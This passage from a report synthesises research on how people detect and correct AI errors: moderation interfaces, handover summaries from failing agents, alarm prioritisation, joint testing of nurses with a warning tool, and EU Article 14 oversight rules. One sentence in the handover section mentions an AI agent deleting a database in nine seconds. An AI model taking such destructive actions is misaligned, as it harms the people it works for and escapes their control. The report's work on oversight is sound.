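An interface can help people correct an answer by giving arguments for and against several options without recommending one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people reporting illegal social media posts. The 450 online participants, all in Germany, looked through a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal. For each illegal post, they had to choose which provision of German criminal law it broke and explain why.

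A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. Everyone with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and wrong help on the other.

| Measure | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
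| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The arguments helped even though, when the AI was wrong, the wrong provision came with stronger supporting arguments than the others. They helped most when the wrong provision closely resembled the right one, and less when it was irrelevant, because people were already better at rejecting irrelevant provisions.

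Whether this design gives more right answers overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If *e* is its error rate, the arguments gain 28 percentage points in the wrong cases and lose 4.7 in the right ones, so they come out ahead when

28*e* > 4.7(1 − *e*)

which is true when *e* is above about 14%. An AI that errs in one case in 20 would produce more right answers with a single suggestion. However, the 4.7-point loss was not statistically significant and may not be real. An organisation might also accept a small loss on routine cases if the AI's errors do much more harm than other mistakes.

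Participants who saw the arguments chose better provisions, but they did not write better explanations or choose milder actions against the post. When the AI's suggestion was too broad, 92% of them chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81% of those who saw a single suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance.

Removing the recommendation is not enough to produce this benefit. The radiologists' ranked list also gave several options, but with only reasons in favour of each. In the 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, 228 physicians decided written sepsis cases, and those shown one recommended treatment chose an optimal treatment more often than those shown options to avoid. The benefit may come from the arguments against each option, but nobody has tested the same design on the same task with and without them.

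### Handover summaries from AI agents

When an AI agent gets stuck, the person taking over has to know what it has already done. Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a second, smaller agent that watches the first and hands the task to a person when the first seems likely to fail, for example because it keeps repeating the same action or takes unusually long. The person would receive the original request, the conversation so far, any partial results, and a summary of what the first agent was trying to do and why it could not continue.

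This is still more a proposal than a tested design. In automated runs, the agent succeeded in 75.8% of 512 tasks without monitoring and 83.6% of 517 tasks with it. But the monitored agent handed over only three tasks, and only one of those counted as a success, so handovers can't explain a gain of about 40 tasks. The monitored runs averaged about a tenth of a millisecond, too short for anyone to read a summary. Monitoring made the runs about 12 times as long, but the delay would be trivial for most tasks if it stayed that small.

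The triggers would also miss some of the worst failures, such as an agent deleting a database in nine seconds, because the agent is neither repeating itself nor taking unusually long. The person also can't rely on the summary alone, since an agent that misunderstood the task may base its summary on the same misunderstanding. A useful handover would also need a log of the actions taken, a list of those only half finished, and a note of which ones the person can undo. Researchers could test it by giving people interrupted tasks with and without the summary, then measuring how many they finish correctly and how long they take.

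### Putting alarms in order

People may have all the information they need to recover and still fail because too much of it arrives at once. In the minute before Air France 447's long stall warning, for instance, another alert was sounding most of the time. Control rooms can reduce this problem by filtering out minor alarms and prioritizing critical ones.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of support in a simulated formaldehyde plant, analysing results from 87 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures, the second had prioritised alarms and paper procedures, and the third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same support as the third, plus an AI adviser that detected faults early, warned of their consequences and gave a shortened procedure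 for the situation. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a related experiment on the same simulator, in which the AI panel showed the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded.

The AI adviser helped in the two easier scenarios, where people with it reacted and recovered faster than people with on-screen procedures alone. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. Amazu and colleagues used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success:

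| Support in the hardest scenario | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures and AI | 31% | 45% |

In the first model, prioritised alarms with paper procedures did best, well ahead of AI support. The second model reversed that order, but the first is probably closer to what happened. The second used a single coefficient for the type of support, which assumes that each addition has much the same effect, so it could not easily represent a case where a simpler form of support worked best.

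The data don't show that paper works better than AI. Each group had just over 20 people, so the gap between 52% and 31% is four or five people, and Amazu and colleagues did not compare those two groups directly. The only significant difference in error rates was between ordinary and prioritised alarms.

The AI may have helped so little because identifying a fault sooner is less useful to an operator who can't fix it. Only a worker out in the plant could repair the cooling system, so the operator's job was to keep the reactor stable until the repair was done.

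Prioritising alarms has its own risk, because engineers have to decide in advance which ones are minor. An alarm that is unimportant in most situations could be the only early sign of an unusual failure. Operators therefore need a way to see the alarms the system has filtered out.

### Sending the failure to the right person

A machine that asks for help can also choose whom to ask. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*, Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026) tested this with a robot that collected medicines from shelves. Twenty participants worked in pairs, with one person at a remote screen and the other in the room with the robot. Both solved sudoku puzzles until the robot needed help. The robot failed in five planned ways, such as not finding an object or trying to pick up one that was too large.

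The system scored each person for each failure. In simplified form,

score = ability to fix this failure × (expected benefit − current workload)

where the expected benefit depends on how urgent the failure is and how quickly the person has fixed earlier ones. The person with the higher score got the job. Genua and colleagues compared this with assigning failures at random, and counted a failure as resolved only if someone fixed it within a time limit that was shorter for urgent problems.

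| Measure | Random allocation | Allocation by score |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operators' success | 40.5% | 55% |
| Local operators' success | 99.2% | 100% |
| Team success | 69% | 85% |

The system could give remote operators the failures that suited them, so they did not necessarily become better at fixing failures. The averages imply that they received about half of the failures under random allocation and about a third under the new method, so most of the team's gain probably came from giving more failures to the person in the room, who almost always succeeded. This did not slow the participants' work on their puzzles.

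Random allocation is also a weak baseline, since it can assign a remote operator to move an object that only someone in the room can lift. A simple rule that sent all physical problems to the local person might have achieved much of the benefit. The scoring system needed 20 minutes of data on each pair beforehand, and it depends on every failure belonging to a known type. It could not have assigned anyone to deal with the stale scores on the invented ward, because the program had not detected the failure.

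A hospital could use the idea more simply. After a nurse raises the alarm, she could stay with the patient while the system reports the data fault to a technician and sends the nurse in charge a list of the other affected patients. Someone would still have to make sure that all three tasks were finished.

### What the checks cost

A check takes time on every case, including the great majority where the machine is right. Suppose a program makes 10 errors in 1,000 scores, and a 30-second check on each score raises the number of errors that staff notice from five to seven. The ward would spend more than eight hours on checks to notice two more errors. With the success rates invented earlier for diagnosis (0.6) and correction (0.7), staff would recover from fewer than one of those two on average.

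Preventing a death may justify eight hours of nurses' time, but they would have to take those hours from other patients. Busy staff are likely to skip an optional check, just as people monitor automation less when they have other tasks. Making the check compulsory may not solve this, since a nurse who has to enter her own estimate 20 times a shift could start choosing "low" without thinking.

Sekwenz and colleagues suggest saving the slower help for cases where the AI's confidence is low or the person's choice conflicts with its suggestion. A ward could ask nurses for a quick rating of low, medium or high before showing them the program's score, then show the raw readings and the arguments on each side only when the two differ. This would keep routine cases quick but miss any patient whom the nurse and the program had misjudged in the same way. Nobody has tested this combination.

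| Design | Step it mainly helps | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Detection | Designs of this kind reduced overreliance on AI (Buçinca and colleagues) | Takes time, people dislike it, and right advice may help less |
| Confidence information | Detection | No overall benefit in two student experiments (Tatasciore and colleagues; Pharmer and colleagues) | People may reject more right advice |
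| Optional checking tools | Detection | Faster response to a failure in simulated air traffic control (Bowden and colleagues) | People must choose to use the tool and believe it |
| Explanations and transparency | Diagnosis | Better performance overall, with mixed results on rejecting wrong advice (*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*; Spitzer and colleagues) | Can take time to read and may make an error more convincing |
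| Evidence for and against, without a verdict | Correction | 74% chose correctly when the AI was wrong, against 46% with one suggestion (Sekwenz and colleagues) | About half a minute longer when the AI is right, and no better written reasons |
| Handover summaries | Diagnosis and correction | No test of people taking over (Xu) | Depends on the system noticing that the agent is failing |
| Prioritised alarms | Time and workload | Fewer errors in the hardest control-room scenario, mostly with students (Amazu and colleagues) | May hide an alarm that matters |
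| Choosing who handles a failure | Time and workload | Team success of 85%, against 69% with random allocation (Genua and colleagues) | Needs earlier performance data and known types of failure |

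## Testing whether people and machine recover together

A hospital cannot tell whether its staff can recover from a program's mistakes just by knowing how accurate the program is and how accurate the staff are without it. Suppose that a program and a nurse each sort the same 1,000 patients into stable and deteriorating. Alone, the program is wrong about 100 patients and the nurse about 200. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same 20 patients, and they disagree about another 260. The final number of errors could then range from 20, if the nurse settles every disagreement correctly, to 280, if the nurse settles them all wrongly.

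The real result depends on what the nurse does when she and the program disagree, and neither figure measures that. The program may also sway her before she forms her own view, so she never notices a disagreement. Even a correct final judgement doesn't show that she could treat the patient in time.

### Nurses with an early-warning tool

Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested people and machine together in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025). They had 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. Every case came with a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*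 (2025).

The researchers varied the help participants got from an AI early-warning tool. The tool gave no help, a percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations highlighting relevant data, or both the percentage and the annotations. Participants then rated their concern about the patient on a scale up to 10. Good judgement meant high concern for patients who turned out to be emergencies and low concern for the others.

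*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, compared with having no AI, participants' judgement was 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

The program did badly on some cases that participants found easy without it. Even in these cases, its misleading predictions led them to treat emergencies as non-emergencies, and the reverse. After further analyses, the researchers concluded that participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and that they were neither lazy nor deliberately leaving the decision to the program. If so, recovery failed at detection, although participants' ratings of concern are only indirect evidence of what they noticed.

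### What "110% worse" means

The percentages compare the change in participants' concern with how well they told emergencies from other patients without AI. On the simplest reading, the calculation is

change in judgement = shift in concern towards the right answer ÷ unaided gap between emergencies and non-emergencies

Suppose that without AI, participants' average concern is 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A correct prediction that raises concern about an emergency patient from 7 to 8.8 improves judgement by 1.8 ÷ 3, or 60%. A misleading prediction that lowers it from 7 to 3.7 worsens judgement by 3.3 ÷ 3, or 110%. Participants are then slightly less concerned about the emergency patient than they would be about a non-emergency patient without AI.

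A fall of 110% therefore doesn't mean that participants got every case wrong. The percentage also depends on the size of the unaided gap, so if participants could barely tell the two kinds of patient apart without help, a small shift in concern would produce a large percentage. Judging how dangerous a tool is from this result also requires looking at the ratings themselves.

When participants also had the prediction, annotations made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The tool showed its prediction as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that the bar overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. This was probably because participants could get an answer from the bar at a glance, but still had to interpret the data that the annotations highlighted. On their own, annotations helped and harmed in much the same way as predictions, but less strongly.

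The study measured only judgement. Participants did not have to call a doctor, find out why the prediction was wrong or rescue a patient who was getting worse. A nurse who rated their concern at 4 might still have gone to the bedside and seen that the patient was ill, while a nurse who rated it at 9 might have treated the wrong problem. The study also had only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show how experienced staff would do. The results are strong evidence that a bad prediction can distort judgement in an on-screen task, but they do not show how often people recover from one.

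### Running a joint activity test

The study used *joint activity testing*, which means testing people and machine together on cases where the machine does well, moderately and badly. The researchers treat both the joint testing and the full range of machine performance as minimum requirements (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025).

1. Choose past cases with known outcomes, from easy to hard, including patients who stayed stable. Some should be easy for people and hard for the program, since these show whether the program spoils judgements that staff would otherwise get right.

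2. Run the program on many past cases and select some at each level of performance. For a patient who became an emergency, a predicted risk of 90% is good, 50% is middling and 5% is very bad. Don't tell participants which predictions are which.

3. Have some participants judge each case without the program, to set the unaided baseline. Rotate the cases so that everyone works both with and without it but nobody sees the same patient twice.

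4. Report the results for each level of machine performance separately, beside the baseline for the same cases.

The baseline for how staff perform without the program has to come from the same cases, because the cases the program handles worst may also be the hardest for people. Otherwise, a tester could blame the program for errors that staff would have made anyway, or miss the harm it did on cases they would have found easy.

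Separate reporting can also show who is at risk. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, doctors graded eye images with help from a simulated AI system. Trainees were right 66.5% of the time when the system was right and 41.5% when it was wrong. Experts also tended to do worse when it was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experience seemed to help here, as it did with mammograms. Across tasks, though, Morey, Rayo and Woods may be right that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from AI mistakes.

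Another aim of testing, according to Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, is to anticipate how people and machine will cope with untested situations. The tester plots their joint performance against the difficulty of the case and looks at the shape of the line. A gradual decline is less worrying than a sudden collapse. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a summary for industry, calls such a collapse brittleness.

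The graph can help predict trouble just beyond the tested cases, but it is a poor guide to new kinds of failure. A line drawn from predictions that were wrong by 20, 40 and 60 points might reasonably be used to estimate what happens at 80, but it would be little help in predicting what happens on a night when the program receives no breathing rates. Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that every test misses some weaknesses, and that fixing only the failures it finds can introduce others. They want evaluations to focus on helping people recognise and recover from failures that nobody expected.

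### What an average hides

Suppose that a program gives good predictions 95% of the time, improving nurses' judgement by 60%, and very bad ones 5% of the time, worsening it by 110%. The split is invented, but both effects are within the ranges from the study. The average effect is

0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 110 = +51.5%

A buyer who saw only this figure would learn nothing about the 50 patients in every 1,000 whom nurses judge much worse because of the program. The average could also lead the buyer to choose the wrong product:

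| Program | Effect when right (95% of cases) | Effect when badly wrong (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +60% | −110% | +51.5% |
| Second | +52% | 0% | +49.4% |

The first program has the higher average, but the second never leaves nurses worse off than without it. The second is better if losing a point of judgement does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as gaining a point does good. This is probably true on a ward, because many of the gains come from making nurses surer of what they already thought, while a loss can mean leaving a dying patient alone.

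An average still helps a buyer decide whether to have a program at all. On these figures, the first program is better than none unless a lost point matters more than ten times as much as a gained one. But the buyer needs the separate results to make that comparison.

### Adding a patient who gets worse

A test of recovery also needs a case that unfolds, so that what people do changes what happens next. In a simulated version of the invented ward, the program would rate the man as low risk while his breathing rate rose. He would get worse unless someone treated him, and oxygen would slow his decline without curing the infection. Before the test, a panel of clinicians would set a deadline, such as 30 minutes, after which recovery came too late. Observers would record when each step happened and score the steps separately:

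| Score | What counts as success on the invented ward |
|---|---|
| Detection | Someone questions the "low risk" score, or acts against it because of what they see |
| Diagnosis | The team suspects the infection, finds that the breathing rates stopped arriving at ten o'clock, and identifies the other five patients |
| Correction | The man gets the right treatment, and someone reassesses the other five by hand |
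| Safe end state | By the deadline, the man's condition is within limits that the panel set, no new danger has arisen, and someone is responsible for the next check |

The last row resembles Chen and colleagues' measure of safe recovery for AI systems, which also counted new problems. Observers should also record when the team takes its first stabilising action, because a team can reach safety without completing the diagnosis. Some scenarios should include correct scores that look surprising, so that observers can count false alarms.

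Scoring detection and recovery separately shows a hospital what to fix. Suppose two wards each bring the patient to safety in 30 of 60 trials. On the first ward, staff notice the error in 33 trials and nearly always recover once they do, so the hospital should work on detection. On the second, staff notice it in 57 trials but often fail afterwards, so a more conspicuous warning would hardly help.

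In half the trials, a colleague could announce at a set time that the score is wrong, so that testers can measure how well everyone diagnoses and corrects the error, including those who would not have noticed it. In the other half, testers would measure whether people notice the error without being told.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) supports scoring the steps separately. It lists five functions that technology should support in teams of people and machines. Event detection, sensemaking and adaptability correspond roughly to detection, diagnosis and correction. The other two are coordination and perspective-shifting. On a ward, observers could record whether the nurse who doubted the score told the doctors why.

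Many existing tests use a simpler measure. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticises evaluations of clinical AI that make users accept or reject a recommendation completely. By that measure, a nurse who rejected the "low risk" score and then did nothing for the patient would count as a success, and a doctor who improved on a poor recommendation could be hard to classify.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a method by Gorman and colleagues that measures a whole team of people and machines before, during and after something goes wrong in a simulation. The committee called this kind of work promising but wanted more research to validate it. Research is also needed on newer systems. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviewed 13 reports on AI that carries out tasks with some independence. Only two of them evaluated nurses and AI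 in live work. The review found no study of accountability or redress after an AI error, and called for tests that include the response to failure.

### How many trials are enough

The 3 ÷ *n* limit used for checking a repaired program also applies to people. If a team recovers in all 60 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 5%, since a team with that rate has a 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, chance of recovering every time. In a hospital where staff face 200 dangerous errors a year, a 5% failure rate would mean about ten failed recoveries.

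The trials also have to be independent. If 12 nurses do five trials each, one who never checks the raw readings may fail all five, and another may pass all five because she remembers the first. The hospital therefore learns less from these 60 results than it would from testing 60 people once each. Colleagues who train together may share a bad habit, so testers should recruit from several shifts and wards.

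Only trials in which the machine is wrong count towards the 60. If a program errs once in 100 scores, observers would have to watch about 6,000 ordinary scores to see 60 errors, so testers usually have to plant them. The result then estimates only how often people recover from the kinds of error the testers chose.

Most of the Ohio State laboratory's projects have had only 20 to 30 participants. A test of this size cannot establish that failures are rare. If 25 people did one trial each and nobody failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%. But a small test can expose a serious problem and give a hospital good reason to reject a program. If people fail 20% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure among 25 people is over 99%.

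### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains a rule on human oversight. It covers "high-risk" AI, a legal category that includes systems used in recruitment and critical infrastructure, as well as many AI systems in medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

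- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it in order to detect and address unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

These powers cover much of what a person needs for recovery, but Article 14 sets no test or pass mark for whether people can use them in time. Its most specific check applies to systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

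A regulator could argue that a provider can't show "effective" oversight without testing it, and a joint activity test would be good evidence. A provider might reply that clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a stop button are enough. The warning is the weakest of these, since Bahner and colleagues found that people checked an aid less after a warning than after seeing it fail.

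The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that medical devices are in the later group. A system already on the market by the date for its group is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

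The Act does not apply directly to some high-risk work. In civil aviation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to a similar arrangement, and the Commission has proposed the same for medical devices, a proposal that St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026) discuss in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*.

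Technical standards could still add a test of oversight, but the first one published to support the Act covers providers' quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The US guidance for testing large aircraft, which assumes a three-second delay before the pilot responds, comes closer to a test of recovery. But that delay starts only once the pilot has recognised the fault, so a test that uses it does not show that ordinary pilots would recognise it. None of these rules requires proof that people can recover from the machine's error and reach a safe state.

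### Cost, realism and suspicious participants

A joint test with sixty half-hour trials, three staff and two observers would take 150 hours of people's time, plus the time needed to write scenarios and analyse results. Morey, Rayo and Woods concede that their method is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data, and that it takes considerable expertise. They are developing software and a guide to simpler analysis so that more organisations can use the method.

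A hospital can also spend the money in stages. It could first have 25 people judge cases on a screen, and pay for a full simulation only if the program passes. Testing an early prototype is cheaper than changing a finished product, and staff can later practice on the same scenarios. The cost is harder to justify if the program's errors do little harm, or if the program changes every month and needs a new test each time. With frequent updates, the hospital may only be able to afford to repeat a short set of the most dangerous cases.

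Another objection is that simulated emergencies are unrealistic, because participants know that nobody will die and researchers may plant errors so extreme that anyone would notice them. Testers can reduce the problem by using mistakes that the program made on past patients. They can also make the setting more realistic, as the Imperial College simulation did. Festor and colleagues had an independent panel of intensive-care specialists confirm that their unsafe recommendations were inappropriate, so the researchers did not decide alone what counted as an error.

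*Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies* (Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for naturalistic evaluations, meaning ones close to how people really work. But realistic trials cost more, and they are harder to compare because each team takes the case in a different direction. A simulation is therefore better for learning how recovery fails than for predicting how many patients will die. After introducing a program, a hospital should compare the test results with what happens on its wards, including errors that staff caught before they caused harm.

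The hardest objection to answer is that participants in a test expect errors, so they look harder than they would on an ordinary night shift, when errors are also much rarer. Testers can hide each planted error in a long run of correct scores, but the test soon becomes too long. With one error in every 20 scores, 60 errors require 1,200 scores. Unannounced trials during ordinary simulation training would help more, provided staff had agreed in advance to take part at some point.

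People who suspect that a test contains errors probably catch more of them than they would at work, and they may also raise more false alarms. A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. If nurses who are looking for errors still miss a dangerously wrong score, a busy nurse who expects the program to be right is unlikely to do better.
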